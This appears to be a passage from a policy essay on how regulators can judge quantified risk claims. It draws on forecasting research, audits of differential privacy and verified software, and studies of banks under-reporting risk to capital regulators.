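Vague numbers can provide the same cover. The other half of the senders chose between an exact percentage and a ten-point range, and incentives to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. Imprecision seems to explain at least part of the appeal of words. A regulator who asks outside reviewers for a range so that they can express doubt honestly should also ask them to explain both ends.

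A developer may describe a risk in words without hiding anything. Some senders preferred words even when they earned nothing by misleading anyone, and the developer may have no better estimate to give.

Even a precise number makes its author accountable only if somebody compares the author's forecasts with what happens. A forecaster who gave an event a 3% chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it happens. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that intelligence agencies get blamed for false alarms as well as for missed threats, and that this encourages symbolic changes over real ones. They want rival political camps to agree on transparent measures of performance. Such measures could work for analysts who make hundreds of forecasts, but not for a company forecasting a very rare blackout.

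### What rounding loses

People who prefer to state risk in words often argue that the extra detail in a number is meaningless. An influential intelligence textbook suggests that a seven-in-ten chance differs from a six-in-ten chance only in the analyst's greater conviction. If such differences carry no information, replacing percentages with a few broad categories should not make forecasts less accurate. It might even make them more accurate, because people who answer in percentages tend to be overconfident, and broad categories could make their most extreme answers more moderate.

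Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Its 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date and whether China's economic growth would exceed a given rate. Participants gave their forecasts as percentages, which the researchers then rounded to match the less precise ways intelligence reports express uncertainty. They compared the accuracy of the rounded forecasts with that of the originals.

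The study considered three systems for expressing probability in words. Verbs such as "we judge" imply only that something is more likely than not, which divides the probability scale into two categories. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence divide it into three, and the official lists of phrases divide it into seven. Rounding the forecasts to these categories consistently made them less accurate, even with the phrases that the intelligence agencies recommend. The result did not depend on extreme forecasts, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

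A little algebra shows where the loss comes from. Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster states q. Her expected Brier score (lower is better) is:

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is the unavoidable uncertainty of the event. The second is the penalty for stating q instead of p, so a forecaster who knows p incurs it whenever rounding changes her answer. If her forecasts were spread evenly over the scale and she replaced each one with the middle of its category, her average penalty would be about 12 times as large with two categories as with seven.

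The same formula shows why we can learn little about rare disasters from this kind of test. With seven equal categories, the lowest runs from 0 to about 14%, with a midpoint of about 7%. Rounding either "one in a million" or "one in 2,000" to 7% adds only about 0.005 to the expected score, yet it erases the 500-fold difference between them. That difference decides whether the grid controller meets the legal limit.

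The tournament also differed from a safety review in ways that favoured numerical estimates. Its organisers wrote every question precisely enough for a judge to record the answer later. All the forecasters in the analysis had made at least 25 predictions in a year, and some had worked in teams or received an hour of training, though Friedman and colleagues found that people didn't need to be highly educated or unusually numerate to make useful fine distinctions. Their evidence is strong for political events that someone can check within a few years, but it doesn't establish that a reviewer can tell a 1% chance of a flawed world model from a 2% chance.

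### Two forecasts that "low" could describe

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, gave probabilities that nobody will be able to check for decades. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, compared with 0.38% among the experienced forecasters.

The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the forecasters', but "low", the word Anthropic used for misalignment risk in its September 2026 system card, could describe either figure. An official who heard that both groups considered the risk low would reasonably conclude that they agreed. A government that had decided to act on any such risk above 1% would act if it relied on the experts' estimate, but not if it relied on the forecasters'.

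Narayanan and Kapoor could point to the wide spread of estimates only because the participants had given numbers, though the numbers don't show which group was right. If everyone had written "low", the forecasts would have been just as unreliable and much harder to criticise.

### The case for words

The IPCC chose words partly because, as Budescu and colleagues explain, some of the events in its reports are ambiguous and the sources of uncertainty are hard to measure. Scientists' probabilities for the same event can also vary considerably, and a verbal term lets them endorse the same sentence. It also signals to readers that no single figure would sum up the evidence.

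Budescu and colleagues doubt that this works as intended, because readers often seem to disagree about a term more than the panel's authors do. A quarter of their readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that any of the panel's authors meant that. They recommend printing a range beside each term and making it narrower where the evidence is better. When the ranges were narrower, their readers gave a smaller spread of possible meanings.

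Ambiguity about the event itself is a stronger reason for caution about numbers. The panel wrote, for example, that a system of ocean currents is very unlikely to undergo "a large abrupt transition" this century. Two readers could both put the probability at 5% and still disagree about how large and how sudden a change would count. A percentage attached to "an AI catastrophe" would be ambiguous in the same way, while "a blackout of more than 100,000 homes" can be given a probability because it defines the harm.

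Sometimes an expert has no basis for any number. Although Kent favored stating odds, he wanted to reserve the word "possible" for important events whose likelihood nobody could estimate, as a signal to make contingency plans. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" works much like Kent's "possible". Kent complained that officials rarely accepted such an answer and would ask analysts what they were paid for. Similar pressure from a regulator who insists on a figure for every risk could lead experts to invent figures.

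A reader can also learn more from an analyst's reasons than from a word or a number. Kent describes an analyst who concludes from aerial photographs that an airfield is "almost certainly" military, which Kent equates with about 90%. The analyst's reasons are that all the aircraft there are military and that many are in protected parking areas. A reader who knows these reasons can see that the conclusion is weaker if the aircraft were only visiting for an exercise, but couldn't tell that from "90%" alone.

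The grid reviewers' 1% has the same limitation. If they explain that it mainly reflects doubt about how often severe storms occur, a meteorologist with better records can correct them. But they can give that explanation alongside the 1%. The strongest argument for giving reasons therefore counts against filing a number without them, and it doesn't support filing "very unlikely" without them either.

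Kent's office once had to publish figures it did not trust, because officials had demanded tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts wrote the necessary warnings but worried that somebody would separate the tables from the text, so they printed a notice in red across the tables forbidding their use without the full warnings. A regulator could similarly require the grid company to print the reviewers' doubts about the storm model across the page that carries the "one in a million" figure.

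## Audits of software and machine-learning systems that carried a proof

Some proven bounds concern only what a piece of software does, so anyone who has the code can test them by running it thousands of times. A bound of one blackout in a million years is harder to test, because nobody can wait long enough to count the blackouts. Researchers have tested several kinds of software with mathematical guarantees by running the code, and have often found that it did not do what its developers claimed.

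### How epsilon limits an attacker

The main case is differential privacy, which provably limits how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. Technology companies and public institutions already use this method. Differential privacy is an easier test than a bound on blackouts because it concerns only the software's output and so needs no world model.

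Suppose a hospital trains a machine-learning model on its patients' records and shares the model. An insurer wants to know whether Alice was a patient. To protect her, the hospital adds random noise during training, so that nearly the same model could have resulted without her record. If D is the set of records with Alice's and D′ is the same set without it, the guarantee is:

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

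Here M is the training process and A is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would make the insurer suspect Alice was a patient. The inequality must hold for every A and every person, and also with D and D′ swapped. Alice's record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ.

The insurer's attack has a hit rate, which is how often it outputs "yes" when Alice's record is present, and a false-alarm rate, which is how often it outputs "yes" when her record is absent. The guarantee implies that the hit rate is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. The table shows this limit on the hit rate for a false-alarm rate of 1%, with δ small enough to ignore.

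| ε | e^ε | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 0.21 | 1.23 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 2.79 | 16.3 | 16.3% |
| 5 | 148 | No limit |

Because ε is an exponent, seemingly modest increases greatly weaken the guarantee. At an ε of 0.21, the insurer learns almost nothing, but at 5 the formula's upper limit on the hit rate is 148%, so it doesn't restrict this attack at all.

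An auditor can also use the inequality in reverse. Anyone who measures an attack's two rates can calculate a minimum for the true ε:

ε ≥ ln((hit rate − δ) / false-alarm rate)

The developer's proof gives an upper bound on ε and the attack gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper one, the developer's claim is false.

### A claim of 0.21 and a measurement of 2.79

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used this method on open-source code for training neural networks privately. The code's developers had trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and claimed an ε of 0.21 with a δ of one in 100,000.

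The auditors trained 100,000 networks on a standard set of 60,000 digits. They trained another 100,000 on the same digits plus one extra image, which they deliberately mislabelled and marked with a checkerboard pattern. They measured each network's error on the extra image and guessed that the network had trained on it if the error was below a threshold they chose in advance.

The auditors guessed "yes" for 4,922 of the 100,000 networks trained with the extra image and for 174 of the 100,000 trained without it. With an ε of 0.21, that false-alarm rate would allow a hit rate of at most about 216 in 100,000.

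To allow for luck, the auditors replaced the measured rates with cautious limits, a hit rate of at least 4.491% and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.274%:

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) = ln(16.39) > 2.79

The true ε was therefore at least 13 times the claimed value, and the auditors stated with 99.99999999% confidence that the claim was false. That figure accounts only for sampling error, not for a possible bug in the auditors' own code. Stronger evidence is that they found the mistake in the developers' code and the developers agreed.

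The mistake was in calculating sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change a number before the software adds noise to it. The noise must be proportional to the sensitivity. This code averaged images in batches of 4,096, which divided each image's influence by 4,096, and then capped that influence. When it calculated the sensitivity, it divided the cap by 4,096 again, although the averaging had already happened. As a result, it added only 1/4,096 of the noise it needed.

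The auditors knew of two other privacy programs with very similar mistakes. Such mistakes may survive because too little noise makes a network more accurate, so the developers see a good result and have little reason to look for a bug. They would probably investigate if too much noise had made the network less accurate. In this case, the system seemed to beat the state of the art by a factor of 30. The developers began adding the missing noise, which made the network significantly less useful.

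Nobody's privacy was at stake, since the digits are public and the code was a research project. Tramèr and colleagues calculated that a much smaller audit of 1,000 networks, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

### Errors in widely used privacy libraries

An attack of this kind can show that something is wrong but not where, and testing complicated software this way may take too many runs. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, built a tool that looks inside the program instead. They used it on 12 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programmers build into their products.

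The tool runs the program on one dataset. Each time the program adds noise to a number, the tool records the number, the declared sensitivity and the noisy result. It then runs the program on a second dataset that differs by one person, reusing the recorded noisy results instead of drawing new noise. Everything outside the noise-adding steps should be identical in the two runs, and the inputs to those steps should differ by no more than the declared sensitivity.

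In *Research post*, Erb and Fitzsimons explain the method with a program that counts records, doubles the count and adds enough noise for a sensitivity of 1. Adding a fourth person's record to a set of three raises the result before noise from 6 to 8. Because one person can change the result by 2, the program adds half the noise it needs, and the true ε is twice the claimed one.

The errors in the libraries were mostly this mundane:

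| Type of error | What the code did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sensitivity | IBM's Diffprivlib used the lower limit of a variable twice instead of the lower and upper limits | For ages from 0 to 100, it would calculate a sensitivity of zero and add no noise to one term |
| Wrong sensitivity | SmartNoise SDK cleaned the data, then calculated its result from the original data | One extreme value could change the result by more than the noise could hide |
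| Wrong accounting | MOSTLY AI's software ran two private computations on the same column and counted one | The true ε could be double the reported one |
| Private data used without noise | Meta's Opacus set a training parameter from the exact number of records | The parameter could reveal whether someone's record was present, mainly in small datasets |

The accounting error matters because privacy losses add up. Two computations that each have an ε of 1 can together have an ε of 2, so the total a company reports depends on which computations it chooses to count.

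Programmers introduced another error when they moved an algorithm into a new package. The original research code used the correct sensitivity of 4, but the package used a lower value. The proof was still correct, but it no longer applied to the software people were downloading.

Cebere and colleagues report 13 privacy violations, but their results table marks 12 faults, in eight of the 12 libraries. One of these faults, in SmartNoise SQL, made the software overstate the privacy loss, so it harmed nobody's privacy. The problem in Opacus was not entirely new, because Cebere had reported a similar one in 2022 and it was still there.

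The team told the developers about the faults and gave them 60 days to fix them before publishing the details. According to Erb and Fitzsimons, several libraries have since agreed to add the new checks to their routine tests. The team has promised an update on how the developers dealt with the bugs, but the published paper doesn't include one. The Opacus case also shows that a public report doesn't guarantee a repair.

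To avoid such errors, Cebere and colleagues recommend toolkits such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which let programmers combine only approved components. The testing tool found no faults in the two OpenDP algorithms the team tested. It could not test Tumult Analytics, which one of the team had helped develop, because the tool doesn't work on software that spreads a computation across many machines.

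### Certificates for image classifiers

A change to a picture can be too small for a person to notice and still make a classifier give the wrong answer. Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer.

One way to get such a certificate is to replace each value in the picture with a range and follow the ranges through the network. Suppose one step of the network calculates 2x − y, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. If the classifier outputs the label "cat" whenever the result is positive, no change within those ranges can alter that label. This method takes a great deal of computation for large networks.

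Randomised smoothing works for nearly any network. The certifier adds random noise to the picture many times and counts how often the classifier gives each answer. It then calculates a radius:

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of how often the model gives its top answer, p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The certificate holds only at the confidence level used for the two estimates.

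The meaning of a radius of 0.64 depends on how the certifier measures change, which is usually as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels. Changing every value by one level would be practically invisible, but it measures about 1.5 when values are scaled from 0 to 1, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

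Rounding can make a certificate false even for input changes it claims to cover. The proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers store them with a limited number of digits. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient way to search for inputs that contradict a verifier's claims about an existing network. They also built networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results.

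*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with two tiny weights that should give one answer for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. Because of rounding, an earlier certifier calculated that the network's outputs could not change as the input changed. By that result, every answer would be safe against any change to the input, but moving the input across zero changes the answer. A new, formally verified certifier calculated a maximum rate of change of about 7 × 10⁻¹² rather than zero. The network was designed to expose the flaw, so the example doesn't show how often rounding causes errors in ordinary use. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

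A correct certificate may still offer little security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate gives a distance within which the classifier's answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right. An attacker could alter a picture of a stop sign until the classifier labels it a speed limit sign, and the certifier could then certify that answer. A classifier that gave the same answer to every picture would receive a certificate every time.

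Certificates may even help an attacker who can see them, because they show which changes are not worth trying. They also usually don't cover attacks such as rotating the picture. Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may be more "security theater" than security, since people who hear "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

They accept the reply that any improvement in robustness is still worth having, but think complacency will probably outweigh the benefit. Their mathematical points are sound, but they only argue for their prediction about complacency and do not test it on people who use certified systems. The Swiss survey in which an audit label raised trust in medical AI makes the prediction plausible, but it concerned a different kind of certificate.

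### Bugs around a verified core

Formal verification has a longer record in ordinary software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Their developers had written machine-checked proofs that the code keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, even when messages get lost or machines fail.

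The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The proofs relied on false assumptions about this code. Verdi, for example, deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps would lose data. It also crashed when a client's request arrived in more than one piece.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could lead a tool to accept an incorrect program. The last two were in specifications. The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification, so a user who assumed that "verified" covered duplicates would have been wrong. In a payment system, a bug of that kind could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had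 known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property, and they added a comment to the code saying so.

The proofs did prevent the errors they were meant to prevent. The researchers searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the complex rules by which the servers agree with one another, and found none in a study that lasted more than eight months. They found many such mistakes when they reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its connecting code.

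In the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) argues that the paper should have compared verified systems with systems that engineers checked by other methods, to see which method gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The study can't answer that question, so it shows that verification works but not that it is the best use of a safety budget.

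The audit suggests that regulators should look at the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools. These usually came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the software whose correctness the proofs assumed, yet all 16 bugs arose there. The researchers built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16. For the grid controller, the equivalent would be the code that reads measurements from substations and passes them to the verified program. An inspector who doesn't understand the proof could still test how this code handles a missing or delayed measurement.

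### Claims exact enough to disprove

The privacy audits provide evidence both for and against quantified guarantees. Users who trusted an ε of 0.21 had false assurance, and the proof behind the figure probably made it more convincing. But the auditors could disprove the claim because it was exact, whereas 4,922 hits would not have disproved a promise of "strong privacy protection".

Besides an exact claim, the auditors needed the source code and a computation that took few resources to repeat. Tramèr and colleagues credit the developers with releasing code that matched their paper, without which the audit would have been much more difficult. If a company published a precise ε but kept its software secret, its claim would be much harder to refute.

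A regulator could use the same approach to test part of the grid company's claim. If the company had to hand over its controller and grid model, the regulator could simulate 100,000 separate years. At the claimed rate of no more than one blackout in a million years, the expected number of blackouts is at most 0.1, and the chance of three or more is at most about one in 6,500. Three blackouts would therefore be strong evidence of a mistake in the proof or the code. But the simulation would include only the storms in the company's model, so a run with no blackouts would provide no evidence about storms the model leaves out.

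Passing an audit is also weaker evidence than failing one. The tool that Cebere and colleagues built tests particular pairs of datasets, so it can miss a bug that appears only with others. Tramèr and colleagues likewise note that if the attack had failed with their extra image, it might still have succeeded with another.

### Why the audits give no failure rate

These audits can't show what proportion of proven guarantees fail, because the auditors did not choose their targets at random. Tramèr and colleagues picked a system that was easy to run and claimed unusually good results, and Fonseca and colleagues studied three prototypes. If reviewers knew the proportion, they could base their estimate of residual doubt on a record instead of a guess.

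The rate also depends on what one counts. Cebere and colleagues found faults in eight of 12 libraries, or 67%. Their results table divides the libraries into 21 programs, of which ten had faults, or 48%. They also found no faults in five other Diffprivlib programs, and including those lowers the rate to ten of 26, or 38%. All three figures could be too low, because the team stopped auditing each program at the first bug it detected and could have missed others.

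The faults also differ in seriousness. A program that adds no noise may publish someone's exact data, while one that reveals the size of a large dataset may make almost no difference to anyone. A single failure rate would count each as one broken guarantee.

A better estimate would require auditors to thoroughly search a random sample of systems in use and record how far each system's true ε exceeded the claimed one. Even then, the results would help the grid company's reviewers estimate only the chance of a coding error. They would not help with the reviewers' largest doubt, which is about the storm model, because privacy software has no equivalent of it.

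## Records of numbers used as regulatory targets

The faults in the privacy libraries look like accidents, but a company that needs a low number to get its product approved has a reason to produce one. Goodhart's law describes this situation. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control.

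The danger is greatest where permission depends on a number the applicant helps to calculate, and changing the calculation costs less than reducing the risk. Suppose the grid company's first calculation gives a blackout risk of one in 50,000 per year, and the legal limit is one in 100,000. The company could spend $40 million on backup equipment, or an engineer could spend a week looking for a storm model that predicts milder winters. She wouldn't have to lie, and she might find good reasons to prefer the milder model, but she wouldn't have looked for them if the first result had passed.

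Banks offer the best evidence on how often this happens, because they report thousands of probabilities to regulators and the outcomes are known within days or months.

### Loans that counted and loans that didn't

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors do. Under the international rules of 1988, a loan to a safe company generally needed as much capital as a loan to a risky one. New rules in 2007 let banks use models to estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and hold less capital against loans to safer borrowers. Supervisors had to approve each model first.

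*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the change in Germany, using the central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new approach. Those banks moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models, so for several years they estimated default probabilities for some loans where the estimate affected their capital and for others where it didn't yet.

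Suppose a toolmaker had borrowed from two of these banks, and only one had moved its loan to the new rules. Both banks would estimate the chance that the toolmaker would default within a year, but only the estimate under the new rules would affect capital. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than those that didn't.

Behn and colleagues also sorted the loans under the new rules into four equal groups by reported probability of default and compared those probabilities with actual defaults.

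| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults compared with the reports | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the reports | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the rules required. About 70% of the shortfall was in the group that looked safest. The capital formula is steepest there, so a small reduction in a low probability greatly reduces the capital required.

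The table probably exaggerates the contrast between the groups. Even if banks are honest, sorting loans by reported probability of default puts borrowers whose risk was accidentally underestimated in the lowest group and those whose risk was overestimated in the highest. These errors don't fully explain the pattern, because they should have made defaults in the highest group fall below the reported level, and defaults exceeded it by about 20%. The same-firm comparison doesn't have this problem, and it gives a much smaller gap.

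### Whether the banks knew

The banks told supervisors that the loans under the new rules were less likely to default, yet charged higher interest on them, even to the same firm in the same year. This suggests that the people setting the rates saw risks that the reported figures left out. Supervisors did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues did not have them either, and inferred the rates from repayments and company accounts for a far smaller sample of loans.

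Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same firm in the same year. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found the same pattern in loan syndicates, where several banks lend jointly to one borrower. Honest mistakes could explain this only if the banks that most needed low estimates also happened to make the most optimistic errors.

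Behn and colleagues found the problem in new lending. By 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loans that had not moved to the new rules showed no such difference. The estimates did not change significantly when existing loans came under the new rules, so banks don't seem to have lowered the estimates for those loans, which supervisors would have noticed. Banks couldn't alter an approved model without permission, but some of its inputs were matters of opinion, such as the quality of a firm's management, and staff could leave out bad news.

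Some of this could have happened without anyone deliberately understating a figure. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a borrower's chance of default at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, and the true chance is 0.5%. The bank with the 0.3% estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the business. The register then records 0.3%, which is too low even though the three estimates were right on average. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, though they think the interest rates show that banks knew about the risk. They also say their paper is not about fraud.

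A regulator would face the same capital shortage in either case. The selection effect could also arise among AI developers. If five companies honestly modelled the same grid, the one that assumed the mildest storms would submit the lowest number and might well win the contract.

Another defence of the banks is that the rules were too rigid for anyone to adjust approved models freely, so the models went out of date. Behn and colleagues checked this by comparing two versions of the new approach. Capital requirements tended to be lower and losses higher under the version that let banks estimate more of the inputs. The researchers had too little data for a full statistical test, but this pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if rigid rules were the problem.

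They doubt that regulators could solve the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would then change their lending to suit those models. Checking banks' figures against outside ratings may be a more promising remedy. The under-reporting was weaker for firms rated by an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's figure with the agency's. Only 0.1% of the firms had such a rating, so the evidence is weak.

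### Trading losses above the stated limit

Banks also report a "value at risk" for their trading, which is usually the loss they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. A bank that reports a higher figure needs more capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, tested these figures by counting breaches, the days on which a bank lost more than the reported figure.

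Breaches are useful evidence because they distinguish taking risks from misreporting them. A bank that makes bigger bets should state a bigger limit, and its losses should still exceed that limit on one day in 100. If they exceed it more often, the stated limit was probably too low.

The main sample covered 16 large commercial banks from the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, with 497 quarterly observations. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so accurate limits would produce 0.63 breaches per quarter. The average was 0.54, but breaches were concentrated in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when they averaged 1.52 per quarter, compared with 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. A regulator who looked only at the long-run average would have missed the models' failure during the crisis.

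When a bank's capital, as a share of its assets, was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more breaches that quarter. This is more than twice the average. The analysis compared each bank with its own usual level and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor the crisis in general can explain the increase. Begley and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%.

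Honest error could also explain this pattern. A bank that was badly prepared for the crisis might have lost money, which reduced its capital, and then kept breaching its limits because its model was still wrong. To separate this from gaming, Begley and colleagues used the fact that regulators treat a bank much more strictly once it has five breaches in a year. A bank below that line has a strong reason to state cautious limits, while a bank that expects to cross it anyway has less to lose from understating its risk. The quality of a bank's model should not change suddenly at that line.

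Banks with four to eight breaches in the previous three quarters, which could expect to end up above the threshold, averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, while banks with three or fewer averaged 0.28. Among banks with two to seven earlier breaches, those with four or more averaged 2.48 and those with two or three averaged 0.50.

This test is clever but weak, because only 24 observations fell just above the line. Breaches also cluster when markets are turbulent, so we would expect a bank with more of them last quarter to have more this quarter. Low capital had a stronger effect above the line than below it, which strengthens the evidence, though in the full sample that difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The link between capital and breaches is the more reliable finding.

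That link was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when accurate figures mattered most. The same difference in capital was then associated with 4.35 extra breaches. If AI developers respond to pressure in the same way, a regulator should be most suspicious of a reassuring number when the developer is short of money or racing to release a model before a competitor.

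### What the regulators count

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out a check that compares each bank's stated loss limits with its results over the past 250 trading days. If the true chance of a loss above the limit is 1% a day, the expected number of breaches is 250 × 0.01, or 2.5. The regulator sets the bank's capital requirement by multiplying its stated loss limit by a factor that rises with the number of breaches.

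| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Factor | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | Not applicable |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | Below 0.1% |

In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound to avoid the higher factor, so the supervisor doesn't have to prove the model wrong. An AI regulator with few specialists might find this rule more useful than the factors.

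The Basel Committee acknowledged the test's weakness. An accurate model will leave the green zone about one year in nine by chance. If losses exceed a model's limit on 2% of days, twice as often as the bank claims, the model will still stay in the green zone 44% of the time. No cut-off catches most of the bad models without also flagging many good ones. The Committee adopted the test anyway because it considered an imperfect rule "preferable to a purely judgmental standard".

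The penalties also leave a bank that needs capital now with a reason to cheat. Suppose an honest bank would state a loss of €100 million and hold three times that, €300 million. If it states €80 million instead, it holds €240 million and saves €60 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the stated limit on about 3.1% of days, or about eight times a year. Eight breaches raise the factor to 3.75, which brings the requirement back to €300 million (3.75 × €80 million). On average, the penalty cancels the saving, but the bank gets the saving immediately and the penalty only after the breaches. If markets stay calm, it may never pay the penalty. The bank also faces closer scrutiny, but that too comes later.

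A newer version of the rules, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* (January 2023), applies the check to individual trading desks as well as to the whole bank. A desk with more than 12 breaches of its 99% limit in a year must switch to a standard formula. A second test compares the daily profits and losses that the risk model produces with those from the bank's main pricing systems. It detects a model that leaves out sources of risk, even when there has been no large loss.

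A grid regulator could copy this second test by comparing the company's world model with the grid's real behaviour every day and requiring an explanation whenever they diverged. This would reveal many errors in the model, but not errors that matter only in a storm that hasn't happened yet.

### Three million years without a blackout

Backtesting works for trading limits because breaches are fairly common. For rare disasters, the number of trials it needs becomes impossible. If a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the failure rate is below p with 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

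n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% requires 299 trials without a failure, or a little more than a year of trading days. Showing that it is below one in a million requires about three million. If a trial is one grid running for one year, a thousand grids would have to run for 3,000 years without a major blackout. A single blackout in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

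Even these figures are optimistic, because the trials would not be independent. One storm can hit several neighbouring grids, and they all run the same software. The count would also have to restart after a significant update to the controller.

The outside reviewers' less impressive figure, which includes residual doubt, is much easier to check. Supporting a rate below one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 trials, which a thousand grids would complete in six years. An official could therefore see that figure confirmed or contradicted within a career, unlike the proven number.

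A regulator could also backtest parts of the safety argument. If a backup system must fail less than 10% of the time, 29 successful activations in a row would support that claim, while a limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000. The regulator could check storm frequencies and demand forecasts against new data every season. These checks could show that an input to the "one in a million" figure was wrong, but they would not confirm the figure itself.

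German banks filed estimates of default risk that supervisors could compare with actual defaults a year later, across more than 200,000 loan records. The banks still understated the risk throughout the period that Behn and colleagues studied, up to 2012. Supervisors were checking hundreds of models one at a time, and each model had too few defaults for them to be sure of a bias. An AI regulator that receives one bound on the risk of one catastrophe would be in a worse position, because it would have no past outcomes to check the bound against.

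### Apple's loss per item and loss per day

A number can also mislead when every calculation behind it is correct. When Apple began using differential privacy to collect data from customers' devices in 2016, it didn't publish its value of ε, which limits how much the data can reveal about one person. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues worked out the value by experimenting on a Mac operating system and examining its code, and published the results in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017).

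They found that each item a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, which is reasonably strong protection. But a device could send several items a day, and privacy losses add up. For the four uses Apple had first announced, which included emojis and newly typed words, the system allowed a total ε of up to 16 a day. That limit reset daily, so the total could reach 480 after 30 days.

An ε of 1 lets one person's data multiply the probability of any result by at most 2.7, while an ε of 16 allows a factor of about 8.9 million, which is practically no limit. Both values are correct for the same system because one is counted per item and the other per day.

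The daily total is a worst case that matters only if someone can link the items that came from the same person, and Apple says it removes identifiers from them. The case shows how much the choice of unit can change the reported figure, but it isn't evidence of gaming, because Tang and colleagues didn't show that Apple chose its unit to look good, and no regulator had set a target for it to meet.

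Apple has since published a technical overview with an ε and a daily limit for each use. For emojis, the ε is 4 and the limit is one contribution a day. Outsiders can now add up the privacy losses without reverse-engineering the software. The limits are still daily, so the possible total loss keeps growing for as long as a customer takes part.

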